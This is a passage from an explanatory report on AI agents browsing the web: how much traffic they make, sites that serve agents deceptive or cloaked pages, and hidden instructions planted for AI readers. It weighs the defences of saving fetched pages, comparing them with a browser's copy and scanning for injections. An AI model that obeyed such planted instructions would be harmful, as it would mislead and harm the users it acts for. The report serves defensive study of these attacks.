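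Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials for visitors without accounts. These would let a site limit or block one abusive user of an agent platform without identifying or tracking anyone. Blocking the whole platform would also shut out its honest users.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Recent traffic figures mostly cover all bots, including search and training crawlers, and not only AI agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 2026) put automated traffic at more than half of all traffic reaching sites on its network, and called AI agents the fastest-growing part. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) puts automated traffic at 57.4% of web requests and reports that it passed human traffic in May, more than a year earlier than Cloudflare had forecast. Cloudflare's review of 2025 put AI bots, including training crawlers,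 at an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages, or 8.7% with Googlebot added. Agents working for a particular person therefore probably make up a small part of the 57.4%.

A share of requests is also different from a share of visits. A person's browser may make dozens of requests to load one page with its pictures and scripts, while a fetcher that retrieves only the text makes one. But an agent comparing hotels may open 40 pages where a person would open five.

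HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, counted agents separately and found that retail and e-commerce accounted for 46.6% of agent traffic, PYMNTS reports, based on more than a quadrillion interactions. This shows where the agents it recognized went, but not how many there were compared with people. The company also found that fast browsing, automated form filling and quick checkout, which used to suggest an attack, are now normal for agents. Recognizing an agent may therefore be easier for a site than telling whether it is doing harm.

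All such counts miss agents that the counter can't recognize. For example, an agent in the user's own browser may show the same browser name and home IP address as the user. Some visits are also part human and part agent. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes sessions in which a person browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an assistant. A check on only the first page would classify the whole visit as human.

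Cloudflare's Precursor tries to catch these changes with a script that evaluates behavior throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period, it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly equivalent to websites), or about 2,800 per zone. Lee and Elmore don't report what share of these evaluations found an agent, or an error rate.

Better detection can also look like growth in agent traffic. Suppose agents make 10,000 visits a month to a site. If the site's detector improves from recognizing 40% of those visits to 60%, the recorded number rises from 4,000 to 6,000 even though the traffic hasn't changed.

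### Keeping the page the agent received

Vendors have a growing reason to check what their agents receive. Lee and Elmore describe planned options for AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare's maze for unwanted bots, which originally served pages of real scientific facts. The new options will let site owners send suspected bots a useless summary of a page or deliberately fake content, such as false prices or stock levels. Cloudflare planned to release them toward the end of 2026. They are meant for unauthorized bots, but if the detector mistakes a shopper's agent for one, the shopper could get a false price from an otherwise honest store.

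This also fits poorly with the principle behind Cloudflare's list of problems, that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when the user acts through an agent. If that principle applies to users as well as sites, a shopper's agent is entitled to the same price the shopper would get.

The simplest precaution is to save the pages an agent is served. If an agent tells its user that a hotel takes dogs and the hotel turns the dog away, a saved copy shows whether the model misread the page or the page was wrong. The vendor would need to save both the original response and the text that reached the model, because the harness may have removed hidden passages or page code. The record should also include the time, network address and User-Agent string, since the site may have reacted to any of them.

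A saved copy of the page an agent received can't show what people received at the same address. It is also limited as evidence in a dispute, because unless the site signed the page, the site's operator could claim that the vendor had altered the copy.

### Comparing it with a browser's copy

Chen and colleagues propose that companies whose AI systems answer questions from web pages should also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text found only in the AI's copy. This would have exposed TIME's advertisements for agents. In their tests, warning models about untrusted text did little to reduce the influence of requests a site makes to the model, so they also recommend telling the user about these requests instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

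Their tests revealed two weaknesses in a simple version of this check. Their full method, which allows for page churn, found 97% of planted changes. When they compared each page with only one browser copy, they had to make the test less sensitive to keep false alarms equally rare, and it found 77%. When they counted only added text, they also missed every page they had shortened. A vendor therefore has to look for text missing from the agent's copy as well as text added to it, or it won't notice if a site has removed its cancellation terms.

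Most of the differences a vendor finds will be harmless. In Chen's main survey, well over 100 popular sites altered pages for requests made under AI names, but only four sent AI readers text that people did not get. Users who were warned about every difference would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A vendor could instead warn them only when the difference affects the answer, or when the agent is about to spend money or send private data.

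### Scanning for instructions

A vendor can also scan each page for instructions aimed at AI systems before the model reads it. Scanning takes no extra request to the site and can find injected text that a comparison of copies would miss because every visitor receives it. Chen and colleagues cite *BrowseSafe* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in AI browsers, as an example of work on detectors that examine a page's code.

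The table shows which changes each check could find if it worked well.

| What the site does | Scan for instructions | Flag text only the agent got | Compare both copies fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone a hidden instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Sends only agents a hidden instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends only agents a false biography | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the cancellation terms out of the agent's copy | No | No | Yes |

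A scanner's test-set accuracy can be misleading. Chen's phrase detector found every planted instruction but would have missed three of the four live sites with special text for AI readers. The team's small language model flagged many harmless block notices and sign-in prompts.

Real injections are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a scanner that caught 99% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of other pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight real ones. Their search relied on known phrases, so the true rate is probably higher, but even at ten times the measured rate, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. A vendor could use a fast scanner first and have a slower, more careful model examine the pages it flags.

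### Limits of a second fetch

Fetching every page twice doubles an agent's requests, and many site owners already object to the load from bots. Chen's full method takes about a minute per page, which is too slow for someone waiting for an answer. Chen's team recommends it for periodic audits, and a sweep of the 10,000 most popular domains takes about two hours on one server.

A vendor could also check a random sample of its agents' visits. If it checks a share q of visits, and a site alters the page every time, the chance of checking at least one of n visits to that site is

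1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the vendor samples 1% of visits (q = 1%), the chance of sampling at least one visit is 95% for a site that its agents visit 300 times, but 5% for one that they visit five times. Sampling is therefore likely to find persistent cloaking on popular sites but likely to miss a trap set for a few users.

**Logged-in and personalized pages.** The second request to an account page returns a sign-in form unless it includes the user's login. Including the login means the vendor is using the account twice at once, possibly from two places, which resembles the pattern that Lee associates with account theft. Shops may also change prices or recommendations based on a customer's history, so a fresh browser could get a different page for reasons unrelated to the agent.

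**Content that appears after several steps.** To check the final price of a flight, the second browser would have to repeat the search, choose the same seat and go through most of the booking. It might then hold a second seat or get a price changed by the first booking. Showing the user the final page in an ordinary browser before payment would avoid the duplicate booking, and would work best where a person and an agent already share a session. However, a site that monitors behavior continuously could detect that a person had taken over and switch to the price it shows people.

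A vendor can check whether a site treats its agent differently by requesting the same page as the agent and as a person, then comparing the copies. Unlike outside researchers, the vendor has the real agent and only needs to imitate the person. If both requests come from the vendor's published addresses, however, the site can recognize them and send the deceptive page twice. The copies then match, and the vendor wrongly concludes that the page is honest. Even if one request comes from another address, the site could detect the check because an obscure page was requested twice within a few seconds.

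Disguising the second request also carries a risk for the vendor. Lee and Elmore explain that Cloudflare counts a bot as verified only if it declares itself honestly and does not abuse the trust it has earned. A vendor that sent many undeclared browser requests could lose that status, and with it some of its agents' access. An independent auditor could make the browser requests instead, if sites accepted the practice.

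Some defenses will make comparisons between agent and browser visits less reliable. Cloudflare plans to let sites block, challenge or admit suspected bots at random, so that bot developers can't work out the rules. A vendor that compared only one visit of each kind could then mistake a random refusal for a policy against its agent. Repeated visits would help distinguish the two, but they would also put more load on the site.

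Vendors could avoid some of these problems by using the visits people already make. When a user clicks a source in an answer, software in the user's browser could compare the page with the agent's saved copy. The comparison needs no extra request and uses a real person's browser, but it covers only the links people open, and a page may have changed since the agent fetched it.

### The privacy cost

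A record of what an agent read also shows what its user was interested in, which might be a medical symptom, a divorce lawyer or a job with a competitor. Saved copies of pages can reveal more than a browser's history does, because a copy from a logged-in account may include messages or a bank balance. Some web addresses contain a private code that opens a shared document or resets a password, so sending them to an outside auditor could give the auditor access to the document or account.

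Vendors could reduce these risks by leaving logged-in pages out of routine checks, storing the copies on the user's device, or keeping only the passages that differed. Saving only a hash, a short code calculated from the page, would protect the content but help little with comparison, because a new timestamp changes the hash as completely as a new price does. Deleting copies quickly also protects users, but a traveler may not discover until months after the agent made the booking that the cancellation terms were missing.

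Monitoring by sites also reduces users' privacy. A Hashed User ID hides the username but still lets a site owner follow one account's locations and devices over time. Cloudflare's newer tools also let the owner see which AI agents a customer uses, even if the customer never chose to disclose this.
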